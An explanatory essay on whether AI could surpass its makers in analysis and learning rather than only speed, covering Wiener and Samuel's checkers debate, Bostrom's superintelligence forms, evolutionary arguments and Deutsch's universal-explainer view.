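# Could AI systems surpass their makers in analysis and learning, and not only in speed?

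## What the question asks, and how it arose in 1960

Computers have done arithmetic faster than people since the 1940s. A harder question is whether a machine can also judge a situation better than the people who built it, or learn more from experience than they would, since extra time might not let them close such a gap. Some writers think machines can do both. Others think every gap comes down to speed and memory, so that a patient enough person with enough paper could match any machine. Still others accept that machines could have better judgement but doubt that it would gain them much, because they think most real tasks leave little room to improve on human skill. The answer matters for supervision, because a supervisor can check fast work slowly but may not understand work that rests on better judgement than their own, however long they spend on it.

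Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made an early case that machines could outdo their makers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that machines "can and do transcend" some of their designers' limits, which could make them dangerous as well as effective. He disputed the common belief that a machine can give back only what someone has put into it. He complained that those who held this belief went on to assume that people would always be able to correct a machine.

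### Wiener's two arguments

Wiener had two arguments and did not separate them clearly. The one about speed would hold even for a stupid machine. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people, so a person may work out what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Wiener granted that people can in principle understand every part of any machine they build, sooner or later, but that understanding may come too late. A driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall, and the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Slowing the machine down enough would remove this problem.

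The argument about learning does not depend on speed. A machine that revises its strategy based on past games can arrive at one its maker did not foresee, and slowing the machine down would not give the maker that strategy. Wiener's example was a program for checkers (draughts). He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it, and concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He also credited them with originality in their tactics and in how they weighted the parts of their strategy.

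### How the checkers program learned

The programmer was Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who had described the work a year before. The program that Samuel set out in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* chose its moves by looking ahead. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, usually for at least three moves and for as many as twenty where captures kept the position unsettled. It could not look ahead to the end of the game. Samuel put a complete exploration of checkers at about 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program stopped early and gave each position it had reached a score:

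score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f stands for a feature of the position, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Each w is a weight whose size sets how much the feature counts and whose sign sets whether it is good or bad. The program then worked backwards from the scores to choose a move, assuming that the opponent would always play for the lowest score.

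Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. The program found the weights for these features by playing against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its own during play by comparing the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the features that had raised the first score gained weight, and if it was lower, they lost weight. In effect, these adjustments trained Alpha to give positions first scores that were closer to its look-ahead scores. A feature that repeatedly proved uninformative went to the back of the reserve list, and another replaced it. When Alpha did well enough, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

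A small change in a machine's weights can change its move. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagined a machine that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, but could have used 10:3:2. Suppose one move leads to a position that rates +2, −1 and −1 on those features, and another to a position that rates +1, +1 and 0. With weights of 9:4:4, the moves score 10 and 13, so the machine plays the second. With 10:3:2, they score 15 and 13, so it plays the first.

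Samuel's first test lasted 28 games. He described the program's early play as extremely poor, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. Its learning was also erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. After some repairs, Alpha won 18 games of a second series, lost four and drew six. Samuel said the program needed 8 or 10 hours to outplay its author, a little less than Wiener's figure. Its endgame stayed weak, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Wiener thought this was because the machine applied the same strategy at every stage, though a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

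Samuel also tried plain memorization, in a version of the program that kept its weights fixed and stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. When its look-ahead reached a stored position, it used the stored score, which already reflected several moves of look-ahead, so a search three moves deep could be equivalent to one six moves deep. This version learned good openings but remained poor in the middle game, where the reweighting version was strong.

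### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer wrote. Wiener had set out to refute nearly this same belief, using Samuel's own program as his best evidence.

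The dispute began before either of them was born. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that Ada Lovelace warned in 1842 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do. Alan Turing took up "Lady Lovelace's objection" in 1950 and suggested that people can get originality from a computer by programming it to produce answers they cannot predict.

Wiener could have agreed with Samuel on a good deal. Samuel set the program's goal by fixing the piece-advantage term by hand. He noted that with the term's sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel also supplied the list of features. He would have liked the program to invent its own, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

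Samuel had already granted Wiener the main fact. In his own summary of the work, he said that the program learned to play better than the person who wrote it, starting from features whose correct weights were "unknown and unspecified".

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the rules and the games played, Samuel's claim is true of any machine that works properly, but it doesn't reassure a supervisor, because Samuel himself could not work out the results from the rules. If it covers only what the programmer knew, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. Wiener made roughly this point in *God and Golem, Inc.*, arguing that a designer who had foreseen all of the machine's new habits should have had no trouble beating it.

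Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about control. Wiener thought that people lost some control over a machine when they could no longer foresee what it would do. Samuel thought the machine was following rules he had written to pursue a goal he had given it, and he held to that view. In comments written two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an almost paranoid obsession, though he thought the comparison between brain and computer was no longer as one-sided as Wiener had supposed.

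On the evidence available in 1960, Wiener's example was real but weak. Samuel was no checkers expert, as Wiener admitted, and after a little more instruction and practice he was beating his program again. The program did worse against better players. In 1962 it won a famous game against Robert Nealey, described in McCarthy and Feigenbaum's obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990) as a state champion ranked fourth in the nation. Jonathan Schaeffer, in an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, found nothing in Nealey's tournament results to justify such a reputation. Later computer analysis showed that Nealey had lost from a drawn position by making a single bad move. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

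Wiener did not think machines were ahead in general, either. His article describes a series of ascending levels: tactics, strategy, the considerations that ought to shape a strategy, and the question of how much of the past still applies. Machines with a rigid policy were at the lowest level, and machines that improved their policy were just reaching the next. He thought the brain was still far better in "the higher areas of logic" because it can reorganise itself and does not depend on accuracy and speed. He saw no fixed limit to the level machines might reach, but he expected that for a long time the brain would always be superior at some level. He repeated the point in a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he said that people still learn more easily than machines and are far better at handling data that "haven't yet jelled".

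### Speed, search, evaluation, analysis and learning

Wiener and Samuel argued without a settled vocabulary, so an example will help define some terms. Ana and Ben each have to drive across a city at half past five. Ana uses search, which means she traces possible routes on a map one after another, adding up the minutes before she chooses. If she traces twenty routes in the time Ben takes to trace five, she has an advantage in speed, and Ben can cancel it by starting earlier. Ben may use evaluation, which means judging an option without following where it leads, as when he glances at the river bridge and rules it out without tracing anything beyond it. If Ben picks better routes than Ana when both have traced the same five, because he sees that tonight's football match matters and the roadworks do not, he has an advantage in analysis.

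Learning means getting better with experience. Ben has an advantage in learning if he learns from ten trips what Ana needs a hundred to learn. A navigation service gains an advantage in a different way, by pooling the trips of ten thousand drivers, though a sceptic could fairly attribute that to memory.

Samuel noticed that search can substitute for evaluation, because the further ahead his checkers program looked, the less the quality of its scoring mattered. With unlimited time, nobody would need judgement to play checkers, since anyone could follow every line to the end. "No amount of extra time" therefore cannot include spans like 10^21 centuries. The useful test is whether a person could close the gap with extra hours, years or a working life.

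Samuel's program shows how hard it is in practice to separate speed from analysis and learning. It took about 30 seconds per move and 7.5 milliseconds to score a position, so it could score at most 4,000 positions a turn, more than any human player could. Its improvement from game to game came from better evaluation, since the look-ahead stayed much the same while the weights changed. But its wins over Samuel depended on both the fast search and the learned weights, so they cannot show that it judged positions better than he did.

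The program's learning also relied heavily on speed. A description of the Nealey rematch estimated that the IBM 7094, a later and faster machine than the one Samuel used for his first experiments, did as much arithmetic in a minute as a man at an adding machine could do in a year. At that rate, ten hours of computing equals six hundred years of clerical work. If speed was the program's only advantage, Samuel might have found the same weights himself given those six hundred years. Instead, he learned a little more checkers and started winning, which suggests that in the early 1960s humans still had the advantage in learning.

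### Neural networks and Elo ratings

Samuel's 1959 paper mentions another approach to machine learning, which he set aside as a long way from practical use: begin with a randomly connected net and let reward and punishment shape it. Today's neural networks descend from that idea. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, again called weights. Numbers that describe the input (a board, a picture, a stretch of text) enter a first layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear rule and passes the outcome on, until the last layer produces an answer. Training starts from random weights and therefore from bad answers. For each example the training program compares the network's answer with the right one, such as who won the game or which word came next, and computes an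 error, L. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight w would reduce L, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over very many examples. The method clearly resembles Alpha's, except that nobody has to give the network a list of features. Its inner layers learn to compute whichever features reduce the error, a step that Samuel could not automate.

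To compare players, human or machine, researchers mostly use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. For a player rated 2,000 who meets one rated 1,800, the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, and E comes to 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games. Only the gap counts, so 3,000 against 2,800 gives the same prediction. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points and the opponent loses them. A rating summarises results and nothing else. A program can gain 200 points by searching more positions or by judging each one better, and an experimenter who wants to know which has to hold the search fixed and see how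 much of the gain remains.

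## The case that machines could think better, not just faster

Wiener saw no fixed limit to the level machines might reach, but he had little evidence besides a checkers program. Later writers have argued from facts about brains instead. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about systems that far surpass people in almost every intellectual field.

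### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on jobs that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The reading group compares the three forms to the ways bakers can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

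Thinking better includes both better analysis and learning more from each experience. A group of AI systems that pools its experience also has an advantage in learning, though each member may be no smarter than a person.

Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Taken literally, this undermines the idea that no amount of extra time would let a person match a better mind, because the person could use the time to build such a mind and ask it for the answer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), deals with the same difficulty by stipulating that a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

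In *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) noted that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. But he suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms "may be even more important" than processing power and memory, while admitting that they are harder to predict.

According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about threefold a year over the last decade, and perhaps sixfold for recent models. Algorithms have therefore improved faster than chips, but because spending on chips has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, total computing power has grown faster than the threefold gain from algorithms. The faster improvement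 in algorithms fits Bostrom's claim but doesn't really test it. An algorithm that matches an old image-recognition score with less computing is more efficient, but the figure doesn't show that it recognizes anything its predecessor missed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly criticizes economic models of AI progress, which he thinks describe an explosion in efficiency and leave out intelligence itself.

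It is also unclear what "quality" measures. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* faults Bostrom for giving the nature of intelligence too little space, and Ord points out that researchers have no agreed measure of it. One formal candidate is the score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent does on the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task, so a task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. The formula gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning without reference to speed, but it doesn't help anyone work out where a person falls on the scale.

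### The argument from evolution

According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its resting energy, which our ancestors may have supplied by eating richer food and evolving smaller guts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists other constraints on the brain, including the number of cells, the speed of signals and the reliability of the parts, and notes that an artificial system need not share them. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, adds that the birth canal can widen only so far before it hinders walking, that humans are a young species, and that evolution did not select their brains for science or even for mental arithmetic. If human ability is simply the level at which these pressures happened to balance, there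 is no reason to expect a machine free of them to stop at the same level.

The blog Technically Exists (2018) estimates that evolution took about 50 million years to get from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and about 5 million to get from chimpanzees to humans. Farming is only some 12,000 years old, so civilisation developed much too fast for evolution to keep up. On this view, people are about as intelligent as a species has to be to start a civilisation, because they started one as soon as they could.

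The premise about birth is less secure than it sounds. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* finds that some smaller primates have an even tighter fit between the newborn's head and the pelvis. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues that human childbirth does reflect a conflict between selection pressures, but a more complex one than biologists first supposed. The pelvis also doesn't directly cap the size of the adult brain, since most of the growth comes after birth. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, against an average of 43% in other primates, and leaves open whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply sets the limit. The argument holds in either case, because neither limit applies to a machine.

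Physics is a more serious obstacle. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that physical laws would still constrain the brain even if evolution or surgeons solved the birth-canal problem. *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the reasons. Faster nerve fibres have to be thicker, which pushes neurons apart and cancels the gain. A larger brain needs more energy and has longer pathways, and whales and elephants do not seem cleverer than people despite their larger brains. These are good reasons to doubt that brains could get much better by growing or speeding up, but they mostly concern nerve fibres, which machines do not have.

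*Brain Efficiency* raises the possibility that the brain is already near the practical limit of what anything can compute with a given amount of energy. If so, a better mind would have to use more energy. That would make it more expensive to run, but a data centre is not limited, as the brain is, to a fifth of one body's resting energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, estimates that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before they reached the physical limit for ordinary computing.

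The remaining claim is that evolution did not select for modern tasks. The brain is still powerful, and Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, describes the mind as full of "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". The claim also applies to some tasks better than others. On one leading hypothesis, primate brains grew mainly to manage complicated social lives. If so, there is probably more room to surpass people in mathematics, which was no use to hunter-gatherers, than in reading and influencing other people, which evolution has been improving for millions of years.

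Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how much more than a human a learner could get from the same amount of computing if designers removed each of the limits on human learning.

| Change from human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
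| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human variation combined, and extended | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The top row is based on a comparison between brains and language models. At one piece of data a second, a brain takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years, though it has perhaps 10^14 connections. A standard rule for language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per adjustable number. The row on evolution is based on the fact that evolution searches blindly. For example, it has left the giraffe with a nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it began.

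The rows multiply to between about 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10^10 because some gains may overlap. Every row is a guess. The first three concern what the learner is given, and multiply to between 90 and 300 million. The other four are closer to what Bostrom means by quality, and multiply to between 81 and 300,000, a range wide enough to fit almost any view of how much better a machine could think.

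### The argument from differences between people

People's neurons fire at roughly the same speed, their brains are similar in size, and most people have a similar number of years to learn. Yet some people prove theorems that others could not prove in a lifetime. If speed does not explain the difference, something else about how their brains work must, so minds can differ in quality while running at the same speed. If the small differences within one species matter this much, the larger differences that an AI designer could introduce could matter more.

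One weakness is that brains with similar neurons may still think at different speeds, since a well-organised brain might reach a conclusion in fewer steps. Practice also complicates the comparison, because a grandmaster has usually spent far more hours on chess than an amateur. Still, extra hours do not seem to close the widest gaps. Plenty of people work at mathematics for decades without becoming great mathematicians, which is hard to explain if minds differ only in speed and memory.

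*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, notes that the best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. It argues that anyone who had watched one genius after another lose the top place would have little reason to assume that the current holder is the best possible.

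The pattern is good evidence that the current best is not the limit, but weak evidence of how far beyond it the limit lies. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Going from 100 people to a million multiplies the population by 10,000 and adds 2.4 standard deviations, while going from a million to eight billion multiplies it by 8,000 and adds only 1.5. The group thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, which would make the later gains larger. In any case, machines are not drawn from the human population, so the human curve cannot set their limit.

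### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. Gorillas share almost 98% of their genes with humans, according to Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024). But people run the planet, and the other apes survive largely where people let them. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) describes the chimpanzee brain as smaller and "running the previous generation of software", and takes the comparison as evidence that large gaps in thinking bring large gaps in practical power.

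The comparison with chimpanzees also fits the idea that more time cannot close some gaps in ability. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to build a particle accelerator, and nobody expects them to build one in another million years. If a modest biological change made that much difference, the argument goes, a further change could make a comparable difference, and engineers are not limited to modest changes.

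"Modest" is open to question, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a count of shared genes does not measure how differently two brains work. The main objection, though, is that the accelerator came from culture, the stock of knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to, rather than from the individual brain. A person who grew up alone on an island would be lucky to invent a decent fishing net. People with brains like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time before anyone farmed, so nearly all the growth in human power came as culture grew and the brain stayed much the same. *Limits to Learning* remarks that slices of Einstein's brain would not explain why he was so smart. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* stresses cooperation instead, noting that chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred,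 partly because cleverer primates are better at cheating one another.

The usual reply is that accumulating culture requires a brain capable of it. Bostrom credits our brains with social organisation and the build-up of technology as well as individual cleverness. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have been surrounded by human culture but have picked up very little of it. So something about the human brain made the difference, even if people also needed culture to build cities.

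This reply seems right, but it changes what the example can support. Perhaps the important step was crossing a threshold where brains could pass on knowledge faster than it was lost, and culture produced the later gains. In that case, a mind somewhat better than ours might achieve only somewhat more, unless there is another threshold above our level. We cannot tell from the history of apes whether there is one.

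Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that machines could also accumulate culture faster than people do, because copies of a system could act in many places at once and share what they learned directly instead of through speech. Copies with the same goals might also have less reason to cheat one another. But this mainly supports collective superintelligence, and someone who believes that every gap is due to speed and memory could accept all of it.

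### How high, and how soon

In all three arguments, human ability is the result of a particular history. Unless something ties a machine's limits to that history, those limits would match human ability only by coincidence. Genewein and colleagues therefore call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" for AI collectives and organisations.

Training data could tie AI systems to roughly human level. A system that learns from human writing may lack information that people never wrote down, and it has few examples of anything better than the best human work. Ord lists limits of training data among the points where progress could stall. He adds that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Samuel's checkers program avoided this limit because it learned from its own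 games, where the rules determined who had won. There is no comparable check for wise political advice, so a plateau near human level in that field would not be much of a coincidence.

The arguments don't show how far above human intelligence the limit is, either. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but finds equally little reason to think the limit is far above it. How far machines could surpass us may also depend on which limit they reach first. Ord distinguishes the limits of a type of chip or algorithm from the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and might be unable to predict some chaotic systems.

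In 2009, Bostrom would not say whether human-level machines were a couple of decades or several centuries away. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues thought such machines might arrive within a decade. They cited the progress of AI systems since 2009, and the facts about brains had hardly changed in that time.

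## The case that every gap comes down to speed and memory

Given enough time and paper, a person can carry out every step of a computer program. Some writers conclude that Bostrom's quality superintelligence would just be a very fast mind with a large memory.

### What a person can do with pencil and paper

The argument starts from work in the mid-1930s by Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who independently tried to define a mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It produces its result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity from that person.

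Turing imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and argued that such machines could carry out any step-by-step method. He also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any of the others by following a description of it stored on the tape. Almost every modern computer works this way.

Turing modelled his machines on people. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes his remark from 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". Given enough time and paper, such a person could also do a neural network's calculations, since the network only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed rule.

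According to the same entry, the thesis does not show that a computer could simulate a brain, because nobody knows whether everything a brain does is calculable in Turing's sense. But to match a computer, a person only needs to be able to follow its steps, and nobody seriously disputes that people can do this.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack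 something else, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch again argued that the brain can run any program, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. People could extend both with whatever technology made another mind fast. He added that if the other mind had a special component for some kind of insight, that component would have to work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and send them to ours.

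This step requires brain activity to be computable, which Deutsch derives from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate anything the laws of physics require objects to do. He says he has proved this assuming quantum theory is true, though he expects a better theory to replace quantum theory.

Besides hardware, the case rests on the claim that explanation can reach any idea. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with the investor Naval (2024), Deutsch contrasted explanation with evolution, which moves by small changes that must each leave a living organism. Evolution could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because asteroids strike too rarely to select for one. An engineer, by contrast, can think of a paper wing and reject it without building anything. Deutsch sees no higher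 level than explanation, and he guesses that any true artificial intelligence would also be a universal explainer, able to reach the same ideas as a person.

Patel objected that people differ too much for this to be true. Between 21 and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where, he said, people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difference this common cannot be due to hardware. He compared these adults to people from another culture, who would have to learn a new way of thinking before the physics made sense to them. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat children who look alike in similar ways, which is possible, but he had no evidence for it.

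In his answer about culture, Deutsch in effect concedes that not every gap comes down to speed and memory. If two people have equally good hardware, but one can work out things the other cannot because of what each has learned, the first has an advantage in analysis. Deutsch thinks that gaps in hardware come down to speed and memory, and that learning can close the others.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, since it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by pointing out that people who say a problem is beyond us rarely explain why. That is a fair criticism of Rees, who doesn't say what would cause such a limit. But the lack of an explanation for a limit is weak evidence that there is no limit. A commenter on the *Beginning of Infinity* passage also notes that counterexamples would be hard to find, because no human could think of an idea that is beyond human thought.

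Deutsch's theory is also about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, which he does not believe exists yet. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Clifford Siskin summarizes a talk in which Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI. Deutsch accepted Patel's suggestion that a nearly blank network could work out good chess moves for itself, but not that one could do the same in the economy, where he thinks most value comes from new ideas. So his theory allows for a machine that judges chess positions better than anyone without explaining anything.

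*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies the theory to language models, which it describes as remixing what already exists. A possible counterexample is a claimed proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports OpenAI's claim that a system of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, though disputes about the discovery remain. A proof alone would not satisfy Deutsch. He agreed, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, that a model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem.

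### How far extra time goes

Take a neural network that needs ten billion multiplications to produce one answer. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need ten billion seconds. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

10,000,000,000 / 31,600,000 ≈ 317 years

One step a second is a generous estimate. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes about a minute, and at that pace the job would take 19,000 years. Even at one step a second, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would finish about 3% of it. Ten thousand clerks working around the clock at that rate could in principle finish in 12 days, but if they made one slip in every 10,000 steps, they would make a million slips, and they would have to do everything at least twice to find them.

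All this assumes that the clerks already have the network's weights. If training used a billion examples, and each took about as much computation as three answers, our one tireless person would need almost a trillion years to find the weights by the same method. Universality guarantees that people can follow a program once they have it, but they still need some way to work out which program to follow.

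With arithmetic, at least, a worker who is twice as fast finishes in half the time. Search gives a much poorer return. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead d half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^d positions. Each further half-move multiplies the work by 35. A player who became a million times faster could therefore look ahead only

log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9

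half-moves further, or about two turns for each side. Programs do better than this by pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always happened to try the best move first, it would have to examine only about 35^(d/2) positions, and the same speed-up would buy 7.8 half-moves. But a program that always tried the best move first would need excellent judgement to begin with.

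The same calculation applies to a person who takes longer. Someone who spent a 40-year career on a single chess move, instead of three minutes, would have 1.6 million times as long, enough for an exhaustive search to reach four half-moves further.

Better evaluation can do far more than extra speed. A chess player who could tell at a glance who was winning any position would need to look at only the 35 positions one half-move away and pick the best. Without any evaluation, the player would have to follow every line to the end of the game, which means about 10^123 positions for a game of 40 moves a side. A millionfold speed-up would reduce that to the equivalent of 10^117.

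No human evaluates positions perfectly, but good players do it well enough to skip most of the search. Edge's *Humans* estimates that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who played IBM's computer Deep Blue, could evaluate perhaps three moves a second. That is 540 in three minutes, too few to cover every pair of a move and a reply (35 × 35 = 1,225), so he must have ruled out most moves without examining them.

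In a simple chess endgame, evaluation can replace search completely. Suppose a pawn is five steps from promotion, with only the enemy king to stop it. A beginner who tried every route for the king might have to check up to 8^5, or 32,768, of them. A club player imagines a square on the board with the pawn's remaining path as one side. If the king can step into that square on its next turn, it will catch the pawn. The rule works because a king moves diagonally as fast as it moves straight, and both the rule and the reason take a few minutes to learn.

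### Trading speed for quality

Speed can sometimes improve quality. A scientist with a crude instrument can measure the same thing a hundred times and average the results, which cuts the random error to a tenth. Samuel's checkers program used its fast look-ahead to improve the weights it evaluated positions with. But repetition only helps with errors that vary. If the instrument always reads two degrees too high, the average will also be two degrees too high. Similarly, a person who misjudges a position because they have never understood it may misjudge it every time they look at it.

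A better method can also substitute for speed. Suppose two clerks each have to put a million names in alphabetical order, and each can compare one pair of names per second, day and night. The first compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, or some 16,000 years. The second sorts small piles and repeatedly merges them, which needs no more than 20 million comparisons and takes less than eight months. Someone who saw only the finishing dates would conclude that the second clerk was thousands of times faster, though both work at the same pace.

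As with Elo ratings, the result alone does not show which kind of advantage produced it. The example also offers only limited support to Deutsch's opponents, because the slower clerk could learn the better method in an afternoon.

### Following the steps without understanding them

After 317 years of multiplication, the person would have the network's answer but would not know why it was right. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following a rulebook. A commenter on the passage from Deutsch's book argues that if anything understands there, it is the person and the pencil together. The commenter adds that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for, but could not work out a rule again after forgetting it.

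Turing's definition of a mechanical method as one that needs no insight supports this objection. In 1945 he described the problems suited to an early electronic computer as those that clerks could solve by fixed rules and "without understanding". Because Turing and Church defined computational universality so that understanding would not matter, it cannot show that people can understand everything.

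Deutsch's supporters can accept this. One who posts as alanf says the passages are not about Turing's result. He thinks that if people ever learn how to write an AGI, speed and memory will not limit what they can understand, and he asks where any other limit would come from. Deutsch could answer Searle's example by saying that the person in the room can learn Chinese. Someone faced with a network's baffling judgement could likewise study it until they found what it was responding to and why that mattered, and could then do without the multiplications. This would fit what Deutsch told Naval, that learning is always a creative act by the learner.

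That would work for the pawn and the king, where one rule covers 32,768 routes. It might not work for a judgement that depends on thousands of small considerations and has no shorter summary. Beisbart writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce particular outputs. The reason may be that the science is young, or that some of those outputs have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind.

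Deutsch's reply to a related worry shows the difficulty. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, people could still write it down as f(x) and understand its properties. An engineer can similarly understand how a chess network is built and trained, but that understanding won't explain why the network gives up a rook on move 23 or keep the engineer from losing to it.

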